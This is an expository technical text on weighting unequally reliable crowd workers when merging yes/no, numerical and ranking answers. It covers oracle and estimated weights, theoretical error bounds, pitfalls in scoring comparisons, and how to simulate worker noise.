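Suppose a worker choosing among k options is right with probability p and otherwise picks any of the wrong options with equal probability. The worker's answer then multiplies the odds of the chosen option against each of the others by (k − 1)p/(1 − p), and the oracle weight is the logarithm of that factor. Meir and colleagues attribute this extension to Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2001). A worker who is right 40% of the time has a negative weight on yes/no items but a weight of 0.69 on four-option items, where a guesser would be right only 25% of the time.

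Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more options, because people who err independently rarely choose the same wrong one. With four options, it takes three agreeing workers with 60% accuracy to outweigh one with 90% accuracy, compared with six on a yes/no question. This assumes that the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

An oracle that knows each worker's full confusion matrix does not need to give each worker a single weight. Li and Yu score each option t by adding ln P(t) to the sum of ln C(t, a) over the workers' answers a, where C is the worker's confusion matrix. Consider the worker from the previous section who says yes to 80% of the true yeses but also to 30% of the noes. A yes from this worker adds ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 in favor of yes, while a no adds ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 in favor of no. The no counts for more because this worker says yes easily. If only 12%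 of product pairs match, the P(t) terms give a match a starting disadvantage of 1.99, which a single yes from a 90% worker barely overcomes.

### Numbers

Suppose that each worker's answer is the truth plus an error that averages zero, with variance v. If the weights w add up to 1, the weighted mean has variance

∑ w² × v

When workers' errors are independent and average zero, the weighted mean of their answers has the lowest variance if each worker's weight w is proportional to 1/v, where v is the variance of that worker's errors. The product w × v is then the same for everybody, so shifting a little weight from one worker to another no longer lowers the variance, which equals 1 ÷ ∑(1/v). Meir and colleagues credit this rule to Aitken (1935). It holds whatever the distribution of the errors, and if they are Gaussian, the weighted mean is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true value.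 No set of weights can remove a bias that all the workers share.

When three workers' answers have variances of 1, 4 and 4, their plain mean has a variance of (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1.0, the same as the good worker alone. The oracle weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 lower the variance to 0.67. The weak workers' answers therefore improve the estimate here, whereas they had no effect on the oracle-weighted result in the corresponding yes/no crowd.

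Errors in the weights affect a weighted mean more gradually than they affect a vote. Suppose three workers have variances of 1, 4 and 4. The best weights are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which give a variance of 0.67. An organiser who believes the variances are 1, 2 and 2 gets 0.75. One who gives the 2/3 weight to a weak worker gets 1.92, nearly twice the variance of the plain mean.

Weighting gains little when the workers are fairly similar. In the five-worker example from the first section, the variances run from 0.55 to 1.32. For four items, Meir and colleagues report an error of 0.57 for the plain mean and 0.01 for the oracle, but the estimates printed beside those figures give average squared errors of 0.36 and 0.31. Over many items, the formulas above predict 0.20 and 0.18 for this crowd, so the oracle's advantage is only about 9%.

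### Rankings

The usual model for rankings supposes that a worker compares every pair of alternatives and gets each comparison backwards with probability f, independently of the other comparisons. Pick any candidate for the true order. A worker who ordered a pair the same way contributes a factor of 1 − f to the probability of the answers, and one who ordered it the other way contributes f. Taking logarithms gives

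ln(probability of the answers) = constant − ∑ over workers of ln((1 − f)/f) × (pairs the worker orders differently from the candidate)

The most likely order is the one with the smallest weighted total of Kendall tau distances to the workers' rankings. This is Kemeny's rule with the same log-odds weights as for yes/no items. Independent comparisons can contradict one another, but the Mallows model, which produces only proper rankings, leads to the same weights.

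The five simulated rankings from the previous section show the effect. Two workers put c above d, which is correct, and three put d above c, so the unweighted rule gets that pair wrong. The simulation's settings for the five workers imply weights of 1.05, 0.92, 0.92, 0.69 and 0.29. The workers who put c above d have a combined weight of 1.97 and the others 1.90, so the weighted rule recovers the true order a, b, c, d, e, but only by 0.07.

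Meir and colleagues call this rule approximately optimal in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* and optimal in a later version of the work, on rankings. In the first paper, they prove that no other method can reduce the expected number of reversed pairs to less than half of what the weighted rule gives. The theorem in the later paper concerns a different goal, finding the order most likely to be exactly right. The claims are compatible because the most likely order need not have the fewest expected reversals. Both theorems assume that the organiser knows the true error rates and that all orders are equally likely beforehand.

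Both versions define Kemeny's rule as taking a weighted majority on each pair and then finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities, regardless of the majorities' sizes. Suppose the workers favour a over b by 3.0, b over c by 2.0 and c over a by 0.5. Every ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities. The standard rule contradicts the weakest and returns a, b, c, while the published definition produces a three-way tie. The proof of the factor of two uses the published definition, but the maximum-likelihood result needs the standard one.

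### Guarantees for estimated weights

None of these weights is available in practice. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) studies an organiser who knows only each worker's score on some test questions. It points out that no decision rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies.

Li and Yu prove upper limits on the expected share of wrong answers for any number of workers and items. For yes/no items that all n workers answer, the limits depend on each worker's edge over guessing, e = 2p − 1. Majority voting errs at most

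exp(−n × (average edge)² / 2)

of the time, provided that the average edge is positive. With weights proportional to the workers' true edges, the limit is

exp(−n × q / 2)

where q is the average of e², the same number that appears in Karger and colleagues' condition for belief propagation. The oracle is at least as accurate as any other rule, so this limit covers it too. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance of the edges. If everyone is equally good, the limits coincide, and the more the workers differ, the more there is to gain from knowing who is who.

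*Cheaper and Better* proves a limit for weights that come from estimates. The estimates only have to be right on average, and could come from a few control questions. The limit is exp(−n × q² / 2), with q squared because noise in the weights adds to noise in the answers. The following table compares the quantities that multiply n/2 in each case. Larger numbers mean a better guarantee:

| Crowd | Majority voting | Known reliabilities | Estimated reliabilities |
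|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone right 70% of the time | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Half right 90%, half right 60% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One in five always right, the rest guessing | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Half right 90%, half right 10% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Estimated weights have a better guarantee than majority voting only in the bottom row, where half the crowd is nearly always wrong. More generally, their guarantee can be better only if some workers do worse than guessing. Otherwise, every edge lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the edge itself, and the third column can't exceed the first. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that estimated weights help an ordinary crowd. It has to allow for very poor estimates, such as those based on a single question.

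An upper limit on the error rate can also be far above the actual rate. For the 90/60/60 crowd, the limits are 79% for majority voting and 70% with known reliabilities, but the actual error rates are 21% and 10%. In the crowd where one worker in five is always right, guaranteeing at most 1% errors from these limits takes 231 workers by majority voting and 47 with known reliabilities. Five would be enough if the organiser knew which of them was always right. The formulas are more useful for showing what accuracy depends on than for planning a budget.

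The same limits apply when items have more answer options and when workers answer only some of the items. If workers answer only a small share, the formula uses roughly the number of answers per item instead of the number of workers. Li and Yu also show that, as the crowd grows, majority voting approaches perfect accuracy if the average worker does better than random guessing, and is almost always wrong if the average worker does worse. This generalises Condorcet's theorem to workers of unequal skill.

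A further theorem covers a single round of Li and Yu's weighted voting, in which an organiser infers weights from the answers alone by taking a majority vote, scoring the workers against it and voting once more. The theorem applies only if the first majority vote is fairly good. This requires an average worker accuracy of at least 57% with 100 workers, 64% with 31 and 94% with five, which rules out most small panels. When there are many items, the guarantee approaches the one for estimated weights in the table. With a fixed number of items, it improves as workers are added up to about the square root of the number of items (32 workers for 1,000 items), then gets worse because the organiser has more reliabilities to infer from the same items. Li and Yu have no such guarantee for the full method with repeated rounds, which they found hard to analyse.

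### Linear or log-odds weights

The log-odds weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), minimises the actual error when the accuracies are known, while the linear weight, proportional to e, minimises Li and Yu's upper bound on that error. For a worker who is only slightly better than a guesser, the log-odds weight is approximately 2e. At 60% accuracy, the log-odds weight is 0.41 and 2e is 0.40. At 90% they are 2.20 and 1.60, so linear weights undervalue the best workers.

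Linear weights are usually almost as accurate as the oracle's log-odds weights. With one worker who is right 90% of the time and five who are each right 60% of the time, the linear rule is right 89.86% of the time and the oracle 90%. The two rules differ only when all five contradict the better worker. Linear weights then favor the five (1.0 against 0.8), while log-odds weights favor the better worker. This split is rare, and when it happens the five are right almost as often as the better worker.

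The log-odds weight is riskier than the linear weight when accuracies are estimated. A worker who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of answering ten out of ten control questions correctly. If that happens, the worker's estimated accuracy is 100%, the log-odds weight is infinite, and this worker decides every item. The linear weight rises only from 0.6 to 1. *Cheaper and Better* prefers the linear weight for this reason, and because its error is easier to analyse.

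The same work explains why adding workers can reduce accuracy. This never happens with oracle weights, because a bad worker can be given no weight. If the weights are noisy estimates, however, every additional worker adds noise. According to the limit for estimated weights, adding a second worker to one who is right 90% of the time helps only if the second is right at least 76% of the time.

### How many items it takes to learn the reliabilities

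Bonald and Combes ask how many items any method would need to pin down the workers' accuracies on yes/no questions. They assume that yes and no are equally common, that each worker has one accuracy for both, and that every worker answers any given item with the same probability α. The two conditions for triangular estimation, at least three workers who are not guessing and edges that add up to more than zero, apply here too. To estimate everyone's edge to within ε, the number of items has to be at least proportional to

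1 ÷ (α² × a⁴ × ε²)

Here a measures how informative the best three workers are. If they all have the same edge, a is that edge. Bonald and Combes prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer items in the hardest cases, and that their triangular estimation comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this minimum. Statisticians call such a method minimax optimal. A separate condition on the number of items ensures that the signs of the edges are estimated correctly. This condition requires many items when the sum of the edges is barely above zero, because the answers then provide little evidence about which half of the crowd to believe.

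Because of the fourth power, halving the best workers' edges multiplies the number of items needed by 16. If each worker answers only a tenth of the items, two given workers share one item in a hundred, and the number needed rises a hundredfold.

The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, but a standard-error calculation for three workers who answer every item gives a rough idea of how many items are needed. If all three are right 90% of the time, about 50 items are enough to estimate one worker's accuracy with a standard error of five percentage points. For the good worker in the 90/60/60 crowd, the same precision takes about 10,000 items, again because the two weak workers agree only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

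Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, use the same three agreement rates to put a confidence interval around each worker's error rate. They point out that one mistake in three answers and ten mistakes in thirty give the same estimate but justify very different degrees of trust. If each agreement rate is known with 95% confidence, the resulting interval has at least 85% confidence, or 95% if the rates are roughly normally distributed and the formula is nearly linear around them. For the good worker in the 90/60/60 crowd, 10,000 items give an accuracy interval from 79% to 100%. With 1,000 items, the weak pair's agreement rate could be exactly 50%, so the method can't rule out any accuracy at the top of the scale.

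Good weights don't require accurate estimates. In this crowd, the organiser only has to find out which worker to follow, and could choose the one who agrees most with the other two. By a rough calculation, this picks the good worker about 60% of the time with 50 shared items, 70% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000. The method beats majority voting if it picks the good worker more than 64% of the time, which takes somewhere between 50 and 100 items. A fixed panel that answers everything can easily share that many, but few pairs of workers on an open platform do.

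*Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) proves that scoring workers against the others' vote ranks the members of a good committee correctly but underestimates each one's accuracy. If the others' vote is right 80% of the time, a 90% worker agrees with it 74% of the time and a 60% worker 56%. The resulting weights are too similar, which moves the result towards majority voting. This makes it safer but reduces the gain.

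Meir and colleagues prove a guarantee for average proximity when the answers are numbers. They assume that workers answer every item, that their errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and that the answers stay within fixed bounds. If the crowd grows without limit and the number of items grows faster than the logarithm of the number of workers, the estimated variances approach the true ones and the weighted mean is consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth. The plain mean is also consistent under these assumptions, because independent errors cancel in a large crowd, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer the weighted mean. For finite crowds, an intermediate lemma shows that if every estimated variance is within a small fraction of the true one, the squared error exceeds the oracle's by at most an amount proportional to that fraction.

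The version of average proximity that Meir and colleagues recommend for yes/no and multiple-choice items isn't consistent. It underestimates the crowd's mean error rate, which brings the weights closer together. In a large yes/no crowd that errs 30% of the time, it estimates the mean error rate at 21% and the error rate of a worker who errs 10% of the time at about 22%. That worker gets a weight of 1.24, while the oracle weight is 2.20. Meir and colleagues also give a consistent formula but advise against it because the biased one errs on the side of caution.

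### When majority voting is already optimal

For some crowds, no estimator can improve on majority voting, however much data it has. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when majority voting gives the same answer as the oracle on every item. Their main result covers yes/no items and an odd number of workers who all have the same error rate, below 50%. In that case, majority voting and the oracle agree on every item exactly when the error rate is lower than the share of items with the rarer answer.

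If workers share the same error rate and a vote ends 2–1 or 5–4, the opposing answers cancel in pairs and leave the evidence of one worker. The oracle then sides with the majority only if that evidence outweighs any difference in how often yes and no are the correct answer. When both are correct equally often, one worker's evidence is enough at any error rate below 50%, so majority voting is optimal.

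Because 12% of the product pairs match, a 2–1 vote by equally accurate workers makes a match more likely than not only if their error rate is below 12%. If three workers each err 30% of the time, the probability of a match after a 2–1 vote for one is 24%, so the oracle answers yes only when the vote is unanimous. It is right on 89.7% of items, compared with 78.4% for majority voting and 88% for always answering no. The oracle's advantage over majority voting here comes entirely from using the 12% match rate, since workers with equal error rates have equal weights.

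A second condition applies when workers are more accurate on one true answer than on the other, and it depends on the number of workers. Suppose yes and no are equally common and every worker correctly labels 80% of the yeses and 70% of the noes. Majority voting matches the oracle with up to seven workers. With nine, a 5–4 vote for yes should count as a no, because these workers say yes too readily. Adding workers therefore makes the two rules disagree on some items, although the difference in accuracy shrinks towards zero because close votes become rare.

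With more than two options, majority voting gives the same answer as the oracle whenever there is no tie, provided that all workers have the same accuracy, wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, and each option is correct equally often. It still does so when some options are correct more often than others, as long as the difference is not too large. With four options and 60% accuracy, the most common correct answer may be at most 4.5 times as common as the rarest.

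These conditions mostly concern workers who are equally good, the case where weights matter least. Purificato and colleagues extend them to workers whose accuracies vary slightly at random, and to crowds made up of two groups under a restriction on the groups' error rates. The log-odds weights imply that, for three workers of any accuracy on balanced yes/no items, majority voting is optimal unless the best worker's odds, p/(1 − p), exceed the product of the other two workers' odds. A 90% worker has odds of 9 and a 75% worker has odds of 3, so if the best worker is right 90% of the time, majority voting is optimal when the other two are each right at least 75% of the time.

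Checking any of these conditions requires the error rates, which the organiser doesn't have. Purificato and colleagues prove that estimates can be used instead if the condition holds by a large enough margin. The required margin is so strict that the test often fails to certify crowds for which majority voting is optimal. In their simulations, using the estimates in the original condition, without the margin, usually gave the correct result, but this isn't guaranteed.

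## How the comparison is scored

Estimated weights often differ from majority voting by only a few percentage points, so decisions about scoring can change which method wins.

### Error measures

For yes/no and multiple-choice items, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of items a method answers correctly. The error is one minus the accuracy. Accuracy can mislead when one answer is rare. Only about 12% of the product pairs match, so a method that answers no to everything is right 88% of the time without finding a single match. For this reason Zheng and colleagues also report the F1 score:

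F1 = 2 × (matches correctly found) ÷ (true matches + pairs the method called matches)

The score is 1 for a perfect result and 0 for a method that always answers no. In one set of tests, a Bayesian version of the Dawid–Skene model scored exactly 0 when each pair had only one worker's answer, because the model answered no for every pair.

Accuracy and F1 can disagree about which method is better. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 pairs match:

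| | Matches found | False matches | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 20 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Method B | 100 | 80 | 90% | 0.67 |

F1 leaves out the pairs that a method correctly rejects, so it depends on whether the organiser wants to find matches or non-matches. If F1 is calculated for the non-matches, A scores higher, with 0.96 against 0.94.

The oracle minimises the number of wrong answers, which does not always maximise F1. In the previous section's example with a 12% match rate, the oracle is 11 percentage points more accurate than majority voting, but majority voting has the higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45) because the oracle misses two thirds of the matches. Majority voting can therefore beat the oracle on F1 even when the experiment contains no mistake.

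On multiple-choice items, accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. In one of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, workers rate websites from G (general audience) to X (pornographic). Rating an X site as G lowers accuracy as much as rating it R, the category next to X.

When the answers are numbers, the mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more influence. If one method is off by 5 on each of four items, both measures are 5. If another is exactly right on three items and off by 16 on the fourth, its mean absolute error is 4 and its root mean square error is 8. Neither measure shows whether a method tends to overestimate or underestimate.

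For rankings, the Kendall tau distance counts reversed pairs wherever they occur. Swapping the first two of four cities increases the distance as much as swapping the last two, although only the first swap changes which city ranks first.

Meir and colleagues use the same distance to rate workers and to score results, which may favour average proximity over methods that rate workers by another quantity.

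### What "oracle" means in an experiment

In a simulation, the programmer sets each worker's reliability and can give the oracle those exact numbers. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2023) does this for five simulated workers who estimate numbers. The oracle's only information about the items comes from the workers' answers. If the workers err independently, as the model assumes, no estimator can do better on average than the oracle on the measure the oracle's weights are designed for.

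Experimenters can't set the reliability of human workers, so in an earlier and longer version of the same study, Meir and colleagues give the oracle each worker's actual error on the items being scored. This leaks information about the correct answers. With a single yes/no item, each worker's error is either 0 or 1, which together with the worker's answer reveals the correct one, so the oracle is always right.

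Most of their tables use 15 items, where the leak is smaller but still matters. Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time. An oracle that weights them by their true accuracies does no better than majority voting, at 78.4%. On any 15 items, though, the workers' scores usually differ by chance, and an oracle that uses those scores is right about 81% of the time. The gap of about three percentage points comes entirely from the leak, so an estimator has no legitimate way to close it. The leak shrinks as the number of items grows.

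Other weights can give a lower error than this oracle's, although Meir and colleagues call its error the lowest that reweighting the workers can achieve. Suppose three workers estimate a number with errors of +3, −3 and +1. The plain mean is off by 0.33. The oracle, which weights each worker by the inverse of their squared error, is off by 0.82 because its weights don't account for errors that cancel.

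An oracle can also estimate the workers' reliabilities from gold labels. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether merged labels treat social groups equally, uses an oracle that counts how often each worker gave each answer when the gold label was yes and when it was no. If those gold labels come from items outside the test set, the oracle's weights don't depend on the test answers. But the reliabilities are then only estimates, so majority voting can score higher than the oracle.

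Majority voting did win on one of Singer and colleagues' datasets, 5,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They explain that these workers were highly reliable, which left little to gain, and that reliability is hard to estimate when each worker labels only a few comments. Their oracle also estimates four numbers per worker, because it uses separate confusion matrices for comments that mention a discriminated group and comments that don't. They score F1 on ten random test sets, each containing 60% of the data. They say only that the oracle's estimates come from counts against ground-truth labels, so test labels may have leaked into this oracle as well.

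Another reference point is the best single worker, who is more accurate than majority voting in the 90/60/60 crowd but less accurate in the 70/70/70 crowd. Choosing the best worker by their score on the test items overstates that worker's accuracy. If ten workers are each right 70% of the time, the top scorer on 15 items gets 87% on average, by luck alone.

Some estimators also choose one worker and adopt all of that worker's answers. The baseline is then a worker picked at random, which is much easier to beat than a majority vote. The 2023 version of Meir and colleagues' study includes outlines that volunteers traced on microscope images of cells. Average proximity improves on a random volunteer by 43% on their normalised score. When both methods combine the outlines by a pixel-by-pixel vote, the improvement is only 2%.

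### Two normalised scores

An error of 0.15 may be excellent on hard items and poor on easy ones, so Meir and colleagues normalise the errors to compare results across datasets. The two versions of their study do this differently:

earlier score = (Err − Err_majority) ÷ (Err_majority − Err_oracle)

2023 score = (Err − Err_majority) ÷ (Err + Err_majority)

Here Err is the estimator's error. A negative score means the estimator improves on majority voting. The earlier score is 0% for majority voting and −100% for the oracle. Reversing its sign gives the share of the oracle gap (the difference in error between majority voting and the oracle) that the estimator removes. The 2023 score runs from −100% to +100% and doesn't use the oracle.

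| Majority voting's error | Oracle's error | Estimator's error | Earlier score | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −50% | −14% |
| 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.021 | +100% | +2.4% |

In the top row, the estimator removes a quarter of majority voting's mistakes and closes half of the gap. In the bottom row, it makes one more mistake per thousand items than majority voting. The earlier score for this row is +100% because the oracle's advantage is also one mistake per thousand. When workers are about equally good, the denominator is close to zero, and chance variation can produce almost any score. In the earlier version, one rival method scores +123% on a set of human estimates.

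The 2023 score is steadier, but it does not measure how much improvement was possible. The oracle would score −33% in the top row and −2.6% in the bottom row. The percentages are also easy to misread, because −14% means that error fell by 25% and −33% means that it halved.

For numerical answers, both versions mostly use squared error, which changes the scores again. If the top row's figures were root mean square errors, squaring them would give scores of −58% and −28%. Scores for numerical estimates are therefore not comparable with scores for yes/no items.

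In the 2023 version, Meir and colleagues note that a method can have a slightly higher average error than another and still get a better score, because hard samples dominate the average error. This implies that they score each sample separately and then average the scores. Suppose majority voting has errors of 0.40 on a hard sample and 0.04 on an easy one, and an estimator has errors of 0.42 and 0.02. Both methods average 0.22, but the estimator's scores are +2.4% and −33%, which average to −15%. Easy samples can have a very large effect on this average, since an estimator that makes one mistake on a sample where majority voting makes none scores +100%.

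### Drawing workers and items

Running a method once on a human dataset gives only one result, so Meir and colleagues draw n workers and m items at random, without repeats, and run all the methods on the same draw. They repeat this at least 1,000 times for each combination of n and m, usually with 15 items and 10 to 30 workers.

This design allows the number of workers and the number of items to be changed separately. Adding items without adding workers brings a good estimator's error towards the oracle's but not to zero, because it improves the reliability estimates without adding votes to any item. The draws resemble small panels more than an open platform, where an item might get three answers from a crowd of hundreds. Meir and colleagues report similar results in preliminary experiments with missing answers, as long as workers still shared a fair number of items with some others.

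Zheng and colleagues test how the number of answers per item affects each method. They keep all the items and randomly select r of the collected answers to each one, then run the methods on the selected answers. They repeat this process 30 times for each r and average the results. For a dataset of tweets with 20 answers each, r runs from 1 to 20. Lowering r leaves fewer answers for each item and fewer from each worker, so the results don't show which of these reductions hurts a method.

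Repeated draws from one dataset overlap, so they are not independent crowds. If a dataset has 40 workers and each draw takes 30, two draws have about 22 workers in common. At the end of a redundancy curve, where r equals the number of answers collected, all 30 repeats use identical data. A thousand draws can therefore give a very precise average for one dataset but little evidence about the next crowd. Simulations avoid this problem because they can create new workers for every draw.

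### Paired tests, ties and tuning

Using the same draws for all methods allows a paired test, which is based on the difference in error between two methods on each draw. Suppose each method's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across draws, mostly because some draws are harder, while the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of only 3. Over 1,000 draws, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.1 points. With separate draws for each method, it would be about 0.45.

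The 2023 version of Meir and colleagues' study uses paired t-tests at the 95% level to mark results that are not significantly different from the best. With so many draws, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

A researcher can compare two methods item by item without resampling. Suppose that on 1,000 items, method A is right and method B wrong on 30, and the reverse happens on 20. A is one percentage point more accurate, but if the methods were equally accurate, chance would split those 50 items at least this unevenly about one time in five.

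The rule for breaking ties can affect the score more than the choice of estimator. Zheng and colleagues break ties at random, while Singer and colleagues define majority voting so that an even split counts as a yes. If four workers are each right 70% of the time, they split evenly on 26% of yes/no items. When 12% of the true answers are yes, majority voting is right 78% of the time with random tie-breaking, 68% if ties count as yes and 88% if they count as no. Weighted votes seldom tie, so a poor tie rule mostly hurts majority voting.

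Most estimators also have settings, such as the starting accuracies, the number of rounds or the strength of a prior. Singer and colleagues, for example, run 20 rounds of EM from a starting accuracy of 0.7 for every worker. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the one that scores best on the test items has used the gold labels to choose the method. Majority voting has no settings to tune, so it cannot benefit in this way. If ten versions of an estimator are equally good and their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Choosing the settings on other items or another dataset removes this advantage.

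Control questions can leak true answers in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues test hidden control questions by giving the methods some of the true answers and scoring them only on the remaining items. However, they had to simulate most of their qualification tests by sampling 20 of each worker's existing answers and grading them against the true answers. The workers' starting ratings therefore come from the same items used to score the methods.

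### Faulty and missing gold labels

Gold labels can be wrong, which does the least harm when the errors are random. If a share g of the gold labels on yes/no items is wrong at random, a method with a true error of e has a measured error of g + e(1 − 2g). With 5% wrong labels, a perfect method appears to have an error of 5%, and the three errors of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.23, 0.14 and 0.185. The share of the oracle gap is still 50%, because the differences between the errors all shrink by the same factor, but the 2023 score changes from −14% to −11%.

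Gold labels that come from the workers themselves are a bigger problem. *From Appearance to Essence* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) compares methods for merging conflicting claims from websites, which take the place of workers. One widely used dataset has flight information from 38 websites, including those of three airlines, and its gold labels are what the airlines' own sites reported for 100 flights. The airline sites are therefore always scored as correct, so any method that trusts them looks good. Another dataset, about people's children, uses the latest edits as gold labels, and Fang and colleagues consider their quality very poor.

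Many datasets have gold labels for only some of their items. In Zheng and colleagues' website-rating data, 1,517 of 11,040 items have them. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps on simulated data with complete answers by hiding some of the true labels and ranking twelve methods on the rest. The ranking became fully correct only when gold labels covered about 60% of the items.

That result makes sparse gold labels look worse than they are, because some of the methods were practically tied. In one simulation, two of them were right on 66.2% and 66.1% of items, so their order matters little. The best method, at 87%, ranked first with only ten gold labels.

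### Ranking methods without gold labels

Fang and colleagues also propose a way to compare methods with no gold labels at all. They treat each method's output as a guess at the truth and ask how probable the collected answers would be if that guess were right:

1. For each worker, calculate the share of answers that agree with the method's output, and treat it as the worker's accuracy.
2. For each item, estimate how likely a worker who is wrong is to choose each of the wrong answers.
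3. Multiply the probabilities of all the collected answers, assuming that workers err independently, and take the logarithm.
4. Rank the methods by this number, with the highest first.

On the six product pairs, this calculation gives:

| Proposed answers | Items correct | Log-probability of the workers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 6 of 6 | −7.2 |
| Majority voting, with a lucky coin toss | 5 of 6 | −10.2 |
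| Worker 1's answers | 2 of 6 | −6.3 |
| The opposite of the ground truth | 0 of 6 | −7.2 |

The ground truth scores higher than majority voting, but copying the worst worker's answers scores higher still. On yes/no items, any output gets the same score as the output with every answer flipped, and this symmetry gives EM its false peak. Adding items makes a fluke like worker 1's less likely but doesn't remove the symmetry. Using items with many possible answers does remove it, because workers who are wrong then tend to give different answers.

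Fang and colleagues simulated 50 websites, 1,000 items and 20 possible answers per item. When a fifth of the websites were right 80% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, the approach ranked the twelve methods about as accurately as gold labels for 40% of the items would have. When a fifth were always right and the rest always wrong, it still found the best method, but it ranked the others less accurately than gold labels for 2% of the items would have.

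On a version of the flight data, the calculation correctly identified the two best and the four worst methods, even though some websites copied from one another. It ranked the remaining methods in the wrong order, and Fang and colleagues give copying as one reason, because it violates the independence assumption in step 3. The calculation also favours estimators that maximise a similar probability, such as Dawid and Skene's, whether or not their answers are correct.

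## Simulating workers of unequal reliability

The theorems are of little use for panels of ten or thirty workers, because their bounds are loose and mostly concern large crowds. A simulation can directly measure how much of the oracle's advantage over majority voting an estimator achieves with such a panel, but the result applies to real workers only as far as they behave like the simulated ones.

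The recipe is the same for every kind of item:

1. Draw a reliability for each worker from a chosen distribution, the population.
2. Draw a true answer for each item.
3. Draw each worker's answer from a noise model, a formula that turns a true answer and a reliability into a random answer.
4. Run the estimators on the answers alone, and the oracle on the answers and the reliabilities.
5. Score every method against the true answers.
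6. Repeat with new workers and items, and average the scores.

The first three steps contain the researcher's assumptions about how people make mistakes, and every estimator also relies on such assumptions. When the two sets match, the estimator gets exactly the data it was designed for, so a good score is weak evidence that it would do well with other crowds.

### Yes/no and multiple-choice answers

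The one-coin model needs one number per worker, the error rate f:

P(correct answer) = 1 − f

In one-coin data, each worker errs equally often on true yeses and true noes, and all items are equally hard (the next section drops that assumption). Triangular estimation, belief propagation, average proximity and the one-coin version of EM all assume this, so these methods have an advantage on such data.

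A class-dependent simulation gives each worker a confusion matrix instead:

P(worker answers a when the truth is t) = C(t, a)

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulates each worker from a single accuracy, a. The worker recognises a true yes with probability a − 0.10 and a true no with probability a + 0.10, so a worker with 65% accuracy recognises 55% of the yeses and 75% of the noes. Unlike a method with one weight per worker, Dawid and Skene's method can estimate that difference. For workers above 90%, a + 0.10 exceeds 1, so in practice they recognise every no and their overall accuracy is slightly below a.

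Unlike the one-coin model, the confusion matrix can also describe a worker who answers no to everything. The choice of model matters when simulating spammers, who answer without looking. *Balancing Quality and Variation*, a 2025 work on removing spammers from annotation data, found that most filters did far better against simulated spammers who click at random than against those who always give the same answer. But most of the real spammers gave answers distributed much like those of good annotators, so simulated spammers may be easier to find than real ones.

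A simulation must also generate the true answers. Both yes/no simulations described below make yes and no equally common, so estimating how common each answer is has no benefit. In the earlier example with a 12% match rate, knowing that rate improved the oracle's result by 11 percentage points.

For k options, the simplest model splits a worker's error probability f evenly, giving each wrong option the probability f/(k − 1). A more general model gives wrong option w the probability f × γ(w), where the γ's add up to 1 and are the same for every worker. Suppose every worker is right 40% of the time on four-option items. If mistakes are spread evenly, each wrong option gets 20% of the answers, and the most common answer in a large crowd is correct. If three quarters of the mistakes fall on one option, that option gets 45% of the answers and beats the correct one. Weights would not help, because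 all the workers are equally reliable. Evenly spread mistakes favour any method based on agreement, including majority voting, because workers who agree are then usually right.

### Numerical answers

The usual model adds a bias b and random noise to the true number:

answer = truth + b + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance v

The worker's expected squared error is then v + b². If every bias is zero, the inverse-variance weighted mean is the best estimate, and average proximity with squared distances estimates the variances it needs. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019) generate their artificial numbers this way, with no bias, in *Truth Discovery via Proxy Voting*, the long early version of their average-proximity study. An anonymous reviewer objected that assuming no bias excludes people who consistently overestimate, so Meir and colleagues added a bias term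 to their theorems, but not to the artificial data.

The spread of the true values doesn't affect the error of a weighted mean, but it does affect methods that compare items with one another. *Empirical Bayes approach to Truth Discovery problems* (2022) takes an existing estimator's output and pulls each item's value towards the average over all items. If an estimate has error variance v and the truths have variance T, the best amount of pulling reduces the expected squared error from v to vT/(v + T). When v = 0.1, this halves the error if T = 0.1 but reduces it by only 1% if T = 10. Over 1,000 simulated samples per setting, the adjustment helped most when there were few workers and the truths varied little, whichever estimator it started from. Simulations with closely bunched truths therefore favour this method.

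### Rankings

If workers compare each pair independently, as in the model behind the oracle's ranking weights, a single worker's comparisons often contradict one another. With five alternatives and an error rate of f = 1/3 per pair, only about 17% of the simulated sets of comparisons form a consistent ranking.

The Mallows model, which avoids such contradictions, has a parameter φ that runs from 0, for a worker who is always right, to 1, for one who ranks at random:

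P(ranking) = φ^d ÷ Z

Here d is the Kendall tau distance from the true order (the number of reversed pairs), and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With three alternatives and φ = 0.5, the true order has probability 38%, each ranking with one reversed pair 19%, each with two reversed pairs 9.5%, and the complete reversal 4.8%. To draw such a ranking, the program takes the alternatives in their true order and inserts them into a list one at a time. It chooses each position with probability proportional to a weight, which is 1 for last place, φ for one place higher, φ² for two places higher, and so on.

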